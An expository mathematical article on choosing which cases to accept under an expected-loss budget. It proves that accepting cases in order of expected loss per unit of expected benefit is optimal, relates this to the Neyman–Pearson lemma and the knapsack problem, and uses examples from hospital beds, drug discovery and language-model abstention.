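# Optimal selection under an expected-loss budget, and when a score threshold achieves it

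## The selection problem: cases, benefits, losses and a budget

Selection under an expected-loss budget is the problem of choosing which cases to accept when each accepted case brings an uncertain benefit and an uncertain loss, and the average loss must not exceed a limit. Hospitals face this problem when they allocate scarce beds, and drug developers face it when they pick compounds for laboratory work. In practice, people often give each case a score and accept the cases on one side of a cut-off. Whether this method is optimal depends on what the score measures.

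Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*, illustrate the problem with a hospital that has too few intensive-care beds. Admission raises a long-stay patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points and occupies a bed for 20 days. It raises a short-stay patient's chance by 5 points and occupies a bed for 5 days. A doctor who ranks patients by how much treatment helps them will admit the long-stay patients first. If long-stay patients fill 100 beds, 5 beds become free for new patients each day, and the unit saves 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 lives a day. If short-stay patients fill the same beds, 20 become free each day and the unit saves 20 × 0.05 = 1 life a day, twice as many as when the doctor ranks by benefit alone.

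(This takes for granted that at least 20 short-stay patients turn up daily. With fewer, some beds would stand empty, and the hospital should give those to long-stay patients.)

The comparison depends on the number of bed-days used per life saved, which is 200 for long-stay patients and 100 for short-stay patients. The optimal rule, derived in the next section, generalises this by accepting cases in increasing order of expected loss per unit of expected benefit. The hospital in the example knows every patient's length of stay and gain in survival on arrival. A real hospital knows at most how similar patients have fared on average, so the definitions have to allow for that.

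### Definitions

A *case* is one item that a decision-maker must accept or reject. Its *features*, written x, are everything the decision-maker knows about it before deciding, such as a patient's age and diagnosis. Capital X stands for the features of a case drawn at random from the population.

Accepting a case brings a *benefit* R and a *loss* L, and the decision-maker observes neither in advance. Both are measured relative to rejecting the case, so a rejected case has zero benefit and zero loss. For example, if a patient has an 80% chance of surviving on an ordinary ward and an 85% chance in intensive care, the benefit of admitting them to intensive care is 0.05. Kalashnov and colleagues define benefit and cost the same way, and note that a planner who wants to cap total cost can do so by adding the cost of treating nobody to the budget.

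An *acceptance rule* ψ assigns each x a probability ψ(x) of accepting a case with features x. A value of 1 means always accept, 0 means always reject, and a value in between means accepting at random with that probability. Cases with identical features get the same probability because the decision-maker cannot tell them apart.

A *score* s(x) is a single number computed from the features and used to rank cases. Here, cases with lower scores are accepted first. (Kalashnov and colleagues accept higher scores first, which is only a difference of sign.) A threshold rule accepts every case with s(x) below a *threshold* t, rejects every case above it, and may draw lots among cases exactly at t. Much of its appeal is practical, since one ranking serves every budget, as Kalashnov and colleagues observe. A larger budget raises the threshold and adds cases without removing any that the smaller budget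 accepted. Acceptance rules in general need not have this property, since one could accept the middle of a scale and reject both ends.

### Why averages given the features are enough

The *expected loss* l(x) = E[L | X = x] is the average loss over all cases with features x if the decision-maker accepted them all. The *expected benefit* r(x) = E[R | X = x] is the corresponding average benefit. Both are conditional expectations, and neither shows how much individual cases differ. For example, if l(x) = 0.08, then 8 in 100 of these cases might lose a whole unit and the rest nothing, or every case might lose exactly 0.08.

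For a budget on expected loss, the difference does not matter. Suppose that there are finitely many feature values, and let p(x) be the share of cases with features x. The law of total expectation, in the form that Blitzstein, in *Introduction to Probability*, gives it, builds an overall average from the averages of the groups, each multiplied by its group's share. For the loss from accepted cases this gives

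E[L ψ(X)] = Σ p(x) · E[L ψ(X) | X = x].

Within one group ψ(X) is the same number for every case, so it comes out of the average:

E[L ψ(X) | X = x] = ψ(x) · E[L | X = x] = ψ(x) l(x).

Putting the second line into the first,

E[L ψ(X)] = Σ p(x) l(x) ψ(x) = E[l(X)ψ(X)].

The same steps with R in place of L give E[R ψ(X)] = E[r(X)ψ(X)]. If the rule selects at random, the draw must be independent of the case's benefit and loss given x, which holds when the random numbers are generated independently of the cases. For continuous features, the sum becomes an integral and the identity still holds; *Lecture 27*, from a set of probability notes, contains a proof.

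So two populations with the same p, r and l pose the same selection problem, however differently the individual losses scatter. Any link between benefit and loss among cases with the same features drops out too. That rules out a tempting mistake, against which Kalashnov and colleagues warn, of working out a ratio for each individual case and averaging the ratios. Take patients who look alike on arrival. Half of them gain 10 points of survival and stay 5 days, and half gain 2 points and stay 20 days. The individual ratios are 50 and 1,000 bed-days per life, with a mean of 525. But a hospital that admits 100 such patients can expect to use 1,250 bed-days and save 6 lives, which is about 208 bed-days per life. The ratio of the averages, 12.5 days over 0.06 lives, gets this right. (The individual ratios are also unobservable, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated.)

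All of this assumes that the objective and the constraint are both averages. If a rare but ruinous total is a concern, the scatter around those averages matters again. Kalashnov and colleagues accept that heavy-tailed outcomes, or a concern about harming particular subgroups, can call for a different objective.

### The formal problem

The decision-maker chooses ψ to

maximise E[r(X)ψ(X)]

subject to E[l(X)ψ(X)] ≤ α, with 0 ≤ ψ(x) ≤ 1 for every x.

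The number α is the *loss budget*. Expected losses are zero or more, and expected benefits are positive. (A case with no expected benefit could only use up budget, so it can be left out without reducing the total benefit.) For now, the decision-maker also knows p, r and l exactly, and accepting one case does not affect the benefit or loss of another.

Both expressions are linear in ψ, so doubling the chance of accepting some group doubles what that group adds to the benefit and to the loss. Kalashnov and colleagues identify the problem as a form of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag to maximize the total value of its items within a weight limit. Here benefit is value and loss is weight, and because ψ can take fractional values, the packer may take part of an item.

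The budget limits the loss from accepted cases, averaged over all cases, including rejected ones. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) study when to trust a model's output and call the expected loss on the left of the constraint the "marginal deployment risk". They also express the limit as a total, so that over m cases the expected loss from all accepted cases is at most αm. With α = 0.054 and 1,000 cases, the limit is 54 units, whether the rule accepts 100 cases or 900. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the same quantity "generalized risk" when it is computed from a sample.

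A limit β on the loss per accepted case, E[l(X)ψ(X)] / E[ψ(X)] ≤ β, applies to the same expected loss divided by the share of cases accepted, so rejecting harmless cases makes the limit harder to meet. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) allowed eleven language models to decline questions. Under one prompting method, the models answered 87.6% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 8.9% of all questions, or about 10% of those they answered.

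Instead of setting a budget, the decision-maker can choose in advance a number ν, the weight given to each unit of loss, and accept a case whenever its expected benefit minus ν times its expected loss is positive. Kalashnov and colleagues trace this approach, under the name "net monetary benefit", to earlier work on medical costs, and consider it helpful where someone can commit to ν beforehand. The hospital would have to declare how many bed-days a life is worth, whereas to set a budget it only needs to know how many beds it has.

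### What the benefit and the loss can be

In drug discovery, the case is a chemical compound, x is its structure, and accepting it means sending it on to the laboratory. Bai and Jin set the loss to zero if the compound turns out to be active against its target. If it is inactive, the loss is the cost of pursuing it, for which they substitute a standard score of how hard the molecule is to synthesise. The expected loss l(x) is that cost multiplied by the probability of inactivity, so a compound that is easy to make can have a higher expected loss than one that is hard to make, if it is much more likely to be inactive. The benefit depends on what the laboratory wants. Bai and Jin try a constant 1, which counts compounds. They also try the measured activity and, for chemists who want variety, a measure of how much the compound differs from a reference set.

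When a language model answers questions, each case is a question together with the model's candidate answer, and accepting it means releasing the answer to the user. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) score a correct answer at +1 and give a wrong one a penalty specific to the question, because a slip in a practice algebra problem does little harm and a wrong medication dose may cause an overdose. To set penalties for 15,000 questions, they had language-model judges pick, from four questions at a time, the ones where failure would matter most and least, then fitted a statistical model that turned the picks into a continuous scale. If an answer is right with probability p and the penalty for a wrong one is c, the expected benefit is r = p and the expected loss is l = (1 − p)c. At p = 0.9, the expected benefit is 0.9 whatever the penalty, but the expected loss is 0.2 for a penalty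 of 2 and 2 for a penalty of 20.

Lei and colleagues also deduct 2 points when the model refuses a question it had enough information to answer, since the user must then seek help elsewhere. Measured relative to that refusal, a correct answer is therefore worth 3 points, and the loss from a wrong answer is 2 points smaller than its listed penalty.

The loss can be more detailed than right or wrong. For chest X-ray reports written by a model, Bai and Jin compare each report with an expert's on 14 standard findings and define the loss as a weighted sum of the numbers of missed and invented findings.

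A hypothesis test has the same form, although its terminology conflicts with ours. Each case is a possible observation x, and accepting x means putting it among the observations that lead the statistician to *reject* the hypothesis. Lehmann and Romano's *Testing Statistical Hypotheses* describes a test by its critical function φ(x), the probability of rejecting the hypothesis on seeing x, so the critical function is an acceptance rule. The size of the test is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true, and the power is the probability of rejecting it when a specified alternative is true. The statistician wants the most power with a size of at most α.

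To match this with the formal problem, let P₀(x) and P₁(x) be the probabilities of x under the hypothesis and under the alternative, with P₀(x) > 0 for every x, and draw the cases from P₀. Each observation has a loss of 1 and a benefit of P₁(x)/P₀(x), the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the observation is under the alternative. The expected loss is then Σ P₀(x)ψ(x), the size, and the expected benefit is Σ P₁(x)ψ(x), the power. Lehmann and Romano admit that counting every error as 1 misstates the true losses, since a mistake does more damage the further the truth lies from the hypothesis, but they prefer this to using a loss function that nobody knows in practice.

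Testing also gives a good reason to let ψ take fractional values. *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses* (Dudley, 2003) gives an example in which an experiment has outcomes 0, 1 and 2. Their probabilities are 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15 under the hypothesis and 0.008, 0.002 and 0.99 under the alternative. With a size limit of 0.05 and no randomization, the statistician can reject only on outcome 1, and the power is 0.002. Rejecting only on outcome 2, with probability 1/3, has the same size and a power of 0.33. As Dudley says, experimenters very rarely randomize in practice, and would rather choose a size they can attain exactly.

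The readings overlap. For example, *Know When to Abstain* (2025) treats whether to keep or withhold a classifier's prediction as a hypothesis test of this kind, where one hypothesis is that the prediction is correct and the other is that it is wrong.

### An example with five types

A population contains five types of case, each making up 20% of it. The features reveal the type and nothing more. The last column of the table is the *loss-to-benefit ratio*, the expected loss per unit of expected benefit.

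| Type | Expected benefit r | Expected loss l | Loss-to-benefit ratio l/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The loss budget is 0.054 per case, counting rejected cases. Accepting every case of a type adds 0.2 × r to the expected benefit and 0.2 × l to the expected loss. Accepting everybody would yield a benefit of 0.52 at a loss of 0.194, more than three times the budget. Type C has the highest benefit, but accepting all of it would add a loss of 0.06, which alone exceeds the budget. Type B has the lowest loss but only a fifth of C's benefit. The decision-maker must choose which types to accept, and with what probability.

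## The optimal rule: accept cases in order of loss per unit of benefit

One possible rule is to accept the cases with the highest expected benefit first. In the example, these are the C cases, at 1.0 each. The budget covers 90% of them (0.054 / 0.06) and no other cases, so the expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.18 per case.

The decision-maker can do better by trading C cases for A cases. Accepting every A case adds 0.016 of loss and 0.16 of benefit. To keep the total loss unchanged, the decision-maker has to give up C cases with a total loss of 0.016. C cases carry 0.30 of loss per unit of benefit, so this sacrifices 0.016 / 0.30 = 0.053 of benefit, and the swap raises the total benefit by 0.107. Accepting all the B cases adds 0.008 of loss and 0.04 of benefit. Giving up more C cases to offset that loss sacrifices 0.008 / 0.30 = 0.027 of benefit, for a further gain of 0.013. After that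 no swap helps, because D and E cases carry more loss per unit of benefit than the C cases they would replace.

| Type | Probability of acceptance | Loss added | Benefit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| B | 1 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.054 | 0.30 |

The same budget now yields a benefit of 0.30 instead of 0.18.

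### The theorem

Suppose that r(x) > 0 and l(x) ≥ 0 for every x, and that the budget binds. This means that α is positive but smaller than E[l(X)], so accepting everybody would overspend. Then there are a constant c > 0 and a probability a for which the rule

ψ*(x) = 1 if l(x)/r(x) < c,

ψ*(x) = a if l(x)/r(x) = c,

ψ*(x) = 0 if l(x)/r(x) > c

has an expected loss of exactly α, and no rule within the budget has a higher expected benefit.

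To find c, go through the cases in increasing order of their loss-to-benefit ratio and add up the expected losses until the total reaches α. The ratio at that point is c. It must be positive, because cases with a ratio of zero have no expected loss and cannot use up the budget. It must also be finite, because the budget runs out before the last case. If accepting every case at c would overspend, a is the share of them that the budget still covers:

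a = (α − expected loss from cases below c) / (expected loss from accepting all cases at c).

In the example, c = 0.30 and a = (0.054 − 0.024) / 0.060 = 1/2.

Kalashnov and colleagues prove this result using the inverse ratio, benefit per unit of loss. Bai and Jin prove it for the case where no two groups have the same ratio.

### A proof that compares rules case by case

The shorter of two standard proofs is the one Bai and Jin use. Let ψ be any other rule within the budget, and for each x consider the product

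(l(x) − c r(x)) · (ψ*(x) − ψ(x)).

Where the ratio is below c, the left factor is negative. There ψ* accepts for certain, so ψ cannot accept more often and the right factor is zero or positive. Where the ratio is above c, the left factor is positive, ψ* never accepts, and the right factor is zero or negative. Where the ratio equals c, the left factor is zero. So the product is never positive, and neither is its average over the population:

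E[(l(X) − c r(X)) (ψ*(X) − ψ(X))] ≤ 0.

Rearranging gives

E[l(X)ψ*(X)] − E[l(X)ψ(X)] ≤ c · (E[r(X)ψ*(X)] − E[r(X)ψ(X)]).

The left side is α minus the expected loss of ψ, which is at least zero because ψ stays within the budget. Since c is positive, the expected benefit of ψ* is at least that of ψ, which completes the proof. Bai and Jin compare only rules that accept or reject outright, but the same argument works when ψ takes fractional values.

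The product also measures how much less benefit a worse rule achieves. Suppose ψ accepts only 90% of type C. The product is (0.08 − 0.30 × 0.8) × 1 = −0.16 for type A, −0.02 for type B, and zero for the other types, so its average over the five types is −0.036. Because both rules use the whole budget, the benefit gap is 0.036 / 0.30 = 0.12, which matches the difference between the optimal rule's benefit of 0.30 and ψ's benefit of 0.18.

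A rule that equals ψ* in expected benefit must make both sides of the rearranged inequality zero. It therefore uses the whole budget, and the product is zero for every x that occurs with positive probability. The left factor is not zero away from the threshold, so the rule must agree with ψ* there, accepting cases below c and rejecting cases above it. Optimal rules can differ only in how they divide acceptances among cases tied at c.

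### A proof that puts a price on loss

The other proof replaces the budget with a charge of λ for each unit of loss. For any rule within the budget and any λ ≥ 0,

E[r(X)ψ(X)] ≤ E[r(X)ψ(X)] + λ(α − E[l(X)ψ(X)]) = λα + E[(r(X) − λl(X)) ψ(X)].

The inequality holds because the added term is λ times the unspent budget, which is never negative. The expression on the right is called the Lagrangian. It has no constraint linking one case to another, so the way to make it as large as possible is to take each case separately and accept it when r(x) − λl(x) is positive. So no rule within the budget can have an expected benefit above

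D(λ) = λα + E[max(r(X) − λl(X), 0)].

This bound holds for every λ ≥ 0, so we can set λ = 1/c. Then r(x) − λl(x) is positive exactly when l(x)/r(x) is below c, so ψ* makes the choice that maximises the right-hand side for every case. When the ratio equals c, the difference is zero and either choice will do. Because ψ* has an expected loss of exactly α, the added term is zero. The benefit of ψ* therefore equals D(1/c), and no rule within the budget can do better.

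For the five types, λ = 1/0.30 = 3.33, and the budget term is 3.33 × 0.054 = 0.18. Type A has r − λl = 0.8 − 0.267 = 0.533, type B has 0.067, and type C has zero. Types D and E have negative values, which count as zero. Averaging over five equal types gives (0.533 + 0.067) / 5 = 0.12, so the bound is 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30. We already have a rule that achieves 0.30, so that rule is optimal. Other nonnegative values of λ give valid but looser bounds, such as 0.34 at λ = 2 and 0.35 at λ = 5.

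The number λ is the *shadow price* of the budget, the extra benefit per unit of added loss budget at the optimum. Here, another 0.001 of budget would allow more C cases to be accepted, adding 0.0033 of benefit. The shadow price falls as the budget grows, because the rule first accepts the cases with the least loss per unit of benefit.

| Loss budget | Type at the margin | Shadow price λ | Benefit at the top of the range |
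|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.016 | A | 10 | 0.16 |
| 0.016 to 0.024 | B | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.024 to 0.084 | C | 3.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.084 to 0.094 | D | 2 | 0.42 |
| 0.094 to 0.194 | E | 1 | 0.52 |
| Above 0.194 | none | 0 | 0.52 |

λ is not unique when the budget falls at a boundary between two rows. At a budget of exactly 0.024, a small increase would add benefit at a rate of 3.33 per unit of loss, while a small decrease would remove it at a rate of 5. The proof works with any λ between 3.33 and 5, or equivalently any c between 0.20 and 0.30.

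A shadow price also lets the decision-maker judge a new case without solving the problem again, as long as there are few such cases. Suppose a new case has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected loss of 0.10. Accepting C cases with the same total expected loss would bring an expected benefit of 0.33, so the new case is worth accepting.

### Drawing lots at the threshold

The optimal rule accepts half of the C cases, and the decision-maker can choose them by tossing a coin for each. Any other method unrelated to the benefits and losses works as well, such as accepting the C cases with an even record number. The decision-maker can't identify a better half, because the features reveal only the type. Any information that separated good C cases from bad ones would belong in x and would already have split type C into two types with different ratios.

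If two types tie at c, the total benefit is the same however the decision-maker divides the remaining budget between them, provided there are enough cases to use it up. Suppose a sixth type had r = 0.5 and l = 0.15, which gives it the same ratio as C. The last 0.030 of budget would yield 0.10 of benefit whether it went to C cases, the new type or a mixture.

Drawing lots can give two people with identical records different answers, which some institutions will not tolerate. If the hospital in the example must treat everyone of a given type alike, its best option is to accept A, B and D, for a benefit of 0.22. This problem disappears when the ratio varies continuously across the population, because almost no cases then lie exactly at the threshold. Kalashnov and colleagues show that the optimal rule in that case is unique and involves no chance.

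### Why the index divides one average by another

The index l(x)/r(x) is a ratio of conditional expectations, and averaging the individual ratios L/R instead can rank two groups in the wrong order. Of the look-alike patients in the previous section, half gain 10 points of survival over 5 days and half gain 2 points over 20 days. Together they use about 208 bed-days per life saved, but the mean of their individual ratios is 525. In a second, uniform group, every patient gains 5 points over 15 days, so both calculations give 300 bed-days per life. A doctor who ranks by the mean of individual ratios admits the uniform group first. With 1,250 bed-days available, this saves 1,250 / 300 ≈ 4.2 lives, whereas using them for the mixed group would save 6.

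When every benefit is positive, the correct index is also an average of the individual ratios, but one that weights each by the benefit:

E[L] / E[R] = E[R · (L/R)] / E[R].

For the mixed group, this gives (10 × 50 + 2 × 1,000) / 12 ≈ 208. The simple mean weights all patients equally, regardless of how much they benefit.

Another defect of the simple mean is that it depends on whether the doctor writes the ratio as bed-days per life or lives per bed-day. The two halves of the mixed group have ratios of 0.02 and 0.001 lives per bed-day. Their mean is 0.0105, or one life per 95 bed-days, whereas averaging bed-days per life gives 525 for the same patients. In other applications the simple mean has no finite value. When a language model answers questions, a right answer has a benefit and no loss, and a wrong answer has a loss and no benefit. The ratio for a wrong answer is therefore infinite,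 which makes the expected ratio infinite for every question the model has some chance of getting wrong. The ratio of expectations avoids this problem. If the model is right with probability 0.9 and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 2, the index is 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22.

Kalashnov and colleagues point out that the individual ratio is the right index in the ordinary knapsack problem, where the packer knows each item's value and weight. A decision-maker who knows only the features packs a whole group, or a fraction of it, and the group's value and weight are the averages over its cases.

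### Slack budgets, free cases and mixed signs

If α is at least E[l(X)], the budget is slack. The decision-maker accepts everybody, the shadow price is zero, and no threshold is needed. In the example, this happens when α is at least 0.194.

Cases with a positive expected benefit and zero expected loss have a ratio of zero, so the rule always accepts them, and this uses none of the budget. When α = 0, they are the only cases a decision-maker can accept, since accepting any case with positive expected loss would exceed the budget. This argument covers α = 0, which the proof above does not, because it requires c > 0.

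The ranking can also fail when values are negative. Suppose a treatment is expected to do harm, with r = −0.2 and l = 0.10. Its ratio is −0.5, the lowest in the population, so a decision-maker who followed the ranking would accept it first and spend budget to make the patient worse off. Ranking by benefit per unit of loss, from highest to lowest, avoids the error in this example, because the treatment's ratio becomes −0.2 / 0.10 = −2, which puts it last. Kalashnov and colleagues can therefore allow harmful treatments, but they assume that treatment never lowers costs. Without that assumption, ranking by their ratio can also go wrong.

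Expected loss can be negative because it is measured relative to rejection, and rejecting a case may itself cause loss. Consider a hospital that can switch a patient from the standard treatment to a quicker one that works slightly less well, with r = −0.1 and l = −0.06. The ratio is 0.6, twice the threshold of 0.30, yet the hospital should make the switch. It gives up 0.1 of benefit but frees 0.06 of budget, which is enough to accept a fifth of a C case and gain 0.2. The test r − λl > 0 gives the correct decision, since r − λl = −0.1 + 3.33 × 0.06 = 0.1.

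| Expected benefit | Expected loss | Optimal decision when λ = 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Accept if l/r < c |
| Positive | Negative | Accept |
| Negative | Positive | Reject |
| Negative | Negative | Accept if l/r > c |

With both signs negative the inequality turns round, because multiplying by a negative r reverses it. No single ranking by the ratio can serve all four rows, whereas the rule "accept when r − λl is positive" serves every one of them. Its proof is the same as before with the division left out. If ψ* accepts when r − λl is positive and rejects when it is negative, then (r − λl)(ψ* − ψ) is never negative for any other rule ψ. Averaging this gives

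E[r(X)ψ*(X)] − E[r(X)ψ(X)] ≥ λ(E[l(X)ψ*(X)] − E[l(X)ψ(X)]),

and the right side is at least zero if ψ* spends exactly the budget and ψ does not exceed it. Merhav (2013), in *Asymptotically Optimal Decision Rules for Joint Detection and Source Coding*, needed a rule for deciding whether a stream of data is worth keeping and compressing, and proved a lemma of this kind for arbitrary functions. As he notes, they need not be probability distributions or even positive.

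When r is positive everywhere, a change in the budget moves the threshold along a fixed ranking. When r has mixed signs, the ranking may depend on λ. A larger budget lowers λ, and the hospital may then reverse a switch it would have made when beds were scarcer.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma as a special case

The best-known result of this type is Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's lemma on testing one fully specified hypothesis against another. It identifies the most powerful test among those whose size (the probability of rejecting the tested hypothesis when it is true) is at most α.

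The previous section wrote this as a selection problem, with size as the expected loss and power as the expected benefit. Rejecting on an observation x adds P₀(x), its probability or density under the hypothesis, to the size, and P₁(x), its counterpart under the alternative, to the power. The loss-to-benefit ratio is therefore P₀(x)/P₁(x). By the theorem, the most powerful test rejects the hypothesis when this ratio is below c, or equivalently when

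P₁(x)/P₀(x) > λ.

In the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the critical value of the likelihood ratio, usually called k, is the shadow price of size. The test never needs to reject on observations that are impossible under the alternative, because they have zero benefit.

Dudley's three-outcome experiment from the previous section follows the same pattern. The likelihood ratios of outcomes 0, 1 and 2 are 0.01, 0.04 and 6.6, so the best test gives outcome 2 priority for rejection. That outcome has probability 0.15 under the hypothesis, three times the size limit of 0.05, so the test rejects with probability 1/3 when outcome 2 occurs.

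A continuous example is a single measurement x with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The hypothesis is that the true value is 0, and the alternative is that it is 1. The likelihood ratio, exp(x − 1/2), rises with x, so the best test rejects the hypothesis when x is large enough. For a size of 5%, the cut-off is x = 1.645, where the likelihood ratio is about 3.14, and the power is 26%. Raising the size by one point, to 6%, adds about three points of power, consistent with the shadow price.

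### From testing to knapsacks

Before the lemma, statisticians had no general way of choosing what to base a test on. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, remarked that the usual choices seemed to owe much to "a happy intuition". They also recalled that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand doubted that a test could give reliable results merely because an observation was improbable under the hypothesis, while his compatriot Émile Borel thought it could if the statistician chose the right feature of the data. Neyman and Pearson agreed with Bertrand that a test cannot show whether one particular hypothesis is true. They instead proposed looking for rules of behaviour that would not lead to error too often in the long run, and in that sense sided with Borel.

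Once Neyman and Pearson had posed the problem this way, controlling false rejections was easy, because any set of observations that is improbable enough under the hypothesis will do. Choosing among such sets was harder and requires the statistician to specify an alternative. In earlier papers they had suggested a criterion based on likelihood, but on intuitive grounds. Neyman later recalled that they had spent about five years formulating the question correctly, and that the answer then came easily.

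In 1951 the statistician William Cochran studied how to pick a fixed fraction of candidates, using measurements taken beforehand, so that some quality not yet observed would be as high as possible among those selected. The best rule is to select the candidates with the highest expected value of that quality given the measurements. Each accepted candidate takes up one place, so l is constant and ordering by l/r is the same as ordering by expected benefit. Similarly, the hospital doctor who ranks patients by benefit alone would be right if all patients stayed equally long.

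The version with unequal losses comes from George Dantzig, who had been Neyman's student at Berkeley. According to Cottle (2024), in *George B. Dantzig*, Dantzig copied two open problems in mathematical statistics from the blackboard, mistook them for homework and solved them. One concerned the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and he published the result with Abraham Wald. In a recollection reproduced in Isegoria's *George Dantzig explains how linear programming began*, he describes that work in modern terms as proving that Lagrange multipliers exist for a linear program whose variables lie between zero and one. The selection problem has the same structure, with the acceptance probabilities ψ(x) as the variables and λ as the multiplier.

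In 1957 Dantzig solved the knapsack problem for divisible items by taking them in decreasing order of value per unit of weight and cutting the last one to fit. Kalashnov and colleagues trace their theorem to this solution. Type C, of which the optimal rule accepts only half, corresponds to the item that is cut.

### Should the decision-maker fix a budget or a price?

Every budget implies a shadow price, and a decision-maker who sets budgets separately for different problems will usually end up with different shadow prices. Suppose two departments each face the five types. One has a budget of 0.010 and a shadow price of 10, and the other has a budget of 0.090 and a shadow price of 2. Moving 0.001 of budget from the second department to the first reduces the second's benefit by 0.002 and increases the first's by 0.010. If a unit of loss is equally bad in both departments, there seems to be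 no reason to leave the budgets as they are.

Statisticians including Dennis Lindley and Jerome Cornfield raised this objection to testing every hypothesis at the same significance level. In the earlier example, where the true value is 0 or 1, a test with one measurement and a size of 5% has a critical likelihood ratio of 3.14. With 25 measurements and the same size, the critical ratio drops to about 0.014. The tester then rejects the hypothesis on some results that are 70 times more probable if it is true than if it is false, although the consequences of either error have not changed. Keeping the critical ratio at 3.14 would have given a size of 0.3% and a power of 98.8%. Keeping the size at 5% instead raises the power to 99.96% but produces about fifteen times as many false rejections.

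Setting the size at 5% in each experiment wastes power when a laboratory runs both. Suppose it uses one measurement half the time and 25 the other half. The average power is then 63.0%. Applying the theorem to both experiments as a single population, with an average size of 5%, gives them a common critical value of about 2.2. This changes the size to 9.6% with one measurement and 0.4% with 25, and raises the average power to 68.5%.

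Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) say it has long been known that testing every hypothesis at the same level conflicts with maximising expected utility. Bruno de Finetti's argument implies that someone with such a policy will accept a combination of gambles that loses money whatever happens. *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing* measures how fast the losses mount, to separate slightly inconsistent policies from grossly inconsistent ones. Malinsky examines how far this result, which relies on gambles, supports the Bayesian criticism of testing.

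The laboratory example doesn't depend on gambles. I think it settles the question when one decision-maker controls all the budgets and can add up the losses, but often neither condition holds.

A hospital cannot move its empty beds to another city, so if a bed-day has a higher shadow price in one city than in the other, the difference reflects scarcity rather than inconsistent preferences.

Putting a weight on loss also requires people to agree on how many units of benefit offset one unit of loss, and they may never agree. Neyman and Pearson discuss Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict. They write that whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. They conclude that mathematics can show how to control the two errors, but the investigator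 must decide how to balance them. A committee whose members choose weights anywhere between 2 and 10 can still agree that the losses must not exceed 0.054. When expected benefits are all positive, the members also agree on the order in which to accept cases, since l/r does not depend on the weight. They disagree only about where to stop, which the budget determines.

Fixing λ, the weight on losses, also gives poor control over total losses. In the example, the decision-maker accepts every C case at λ = 3.3, for a loss of 0.084, which is 56% over the budget. At λ = 3.4 the decision-maker accepts none of them, and the loss is 0.024, less than half the budget. Kalashnov and colleagues similarly criticize methods that build this weight into the outcome, because such methods cannot hit a target budget exactly and need refitting for each new one. A decision-maker with a hard limit does better to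 set the budget, work out the λ it implies, and compare that λ with the λ of any other problem from which budget could be moved.

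## When a threshold on a score is optimal

As before, expected benefits are positive and expected losses are zero or more. The optimal rule sets a threshold on the loss-to-benefit ratio, l/r. In practice people usually have some other score that was not designed to estimate l/r, such as a severity index for patients or a credit rating for borrowers. A threshold on such a score can still be optimal. For a single budget, the score only needs to put the right cases on each side of the threshold. It must rank cases as l/r does if thresholds on it are to be optimal at every budget.

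### One budget

Suppose the budget is binding, and let c be the value of l/r at which the optimal rule stops accepting. By the previous section, a rule is optimal if and only if it uses the whole budget, accepts cases with l/r below c and rejects cases with l/r above c, except on a set of cases with probability zero. A threshold on s is therefore optimal for this budget if and only if some threshold value t gives such a rule, with random selection among cases at s = t if necessary.

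In the example, with a budget of 0.054, the score must rank A and B above C, and C above D and E. A and B can be in either order or tied, and so can D and E. Of the 120 ways to rank the five types without ties, four work.

Bai and Jin state their optimality result for scores that are strictly increasing in l/r, but their proof needs only a score that accepts the same cases as l/r at the given budget. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) contains a similar remark about the F-measure, which balances missed cases against wrongly accepted ones. Swapping scores among cases on the accepted side of the best threshold does not change which cases are accepted.

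Ranking by expected loss alone is not optimal in the example. The order is B, D, A, C, E, and the budget covers all of B, D and A and a third of C. This rule accepts 66.7% of cases for a benefit of 0.287, while the ratio rule accepts 50% for a benefit of 0.30. The difference comes from the D cases, which use 0.010 of the budget and add 0.020 of benefit. C cases with the same total loss would have added 0.033.

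By the argument in the previous section, a rule ψ that uses the whole budget falls short of the optimum by E[ |l(X) − c r(X)| · |ψ*(X) − ψ(X)| ] / c, so mistakes near the threshold add little to the shortfall. For the D cases, the shortfall is |0.05 − 0.03| × 0.2 / 0.30 = 0.013. If their ratio were 0.31 instead of 0.50, the same mistake would produce a shortfall of less than 0.001. Clémençon and Vayatis (2019) derive a similar formula in *Ranking the Best Instances* for minimizing classification errors when accepting a fixed share of cases. Their formula also weights each misplaced case in proportion to its distance from the cut-off.

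### Every budget

A threshold on s is optimal at every budget if and only if, for all x and x′ outside a set of probability zero,

l(x)/r(x) < l(x′)/r(x′) implies s(x) < s(x′).

Cases with equal ratios may come in any order, but cases with equal scores must have equal ratios.

To prove that the condition is sufficient, choose the threshold t and the acceptance probability at t so that the rule uses up the budget. Suppose this rule sometimes accepts x′ and sometimes rejects x. Then s(x′) ≤ t ≤ s(x), so by the condition the ratio of x is at least as high as that of x′. Since this holds for every such pair, there is a number c that is at least the ratio of every case the rule ever accepts and at most the ratio of every case it ever rejects. The rule therefore has the form that the theorem requires.

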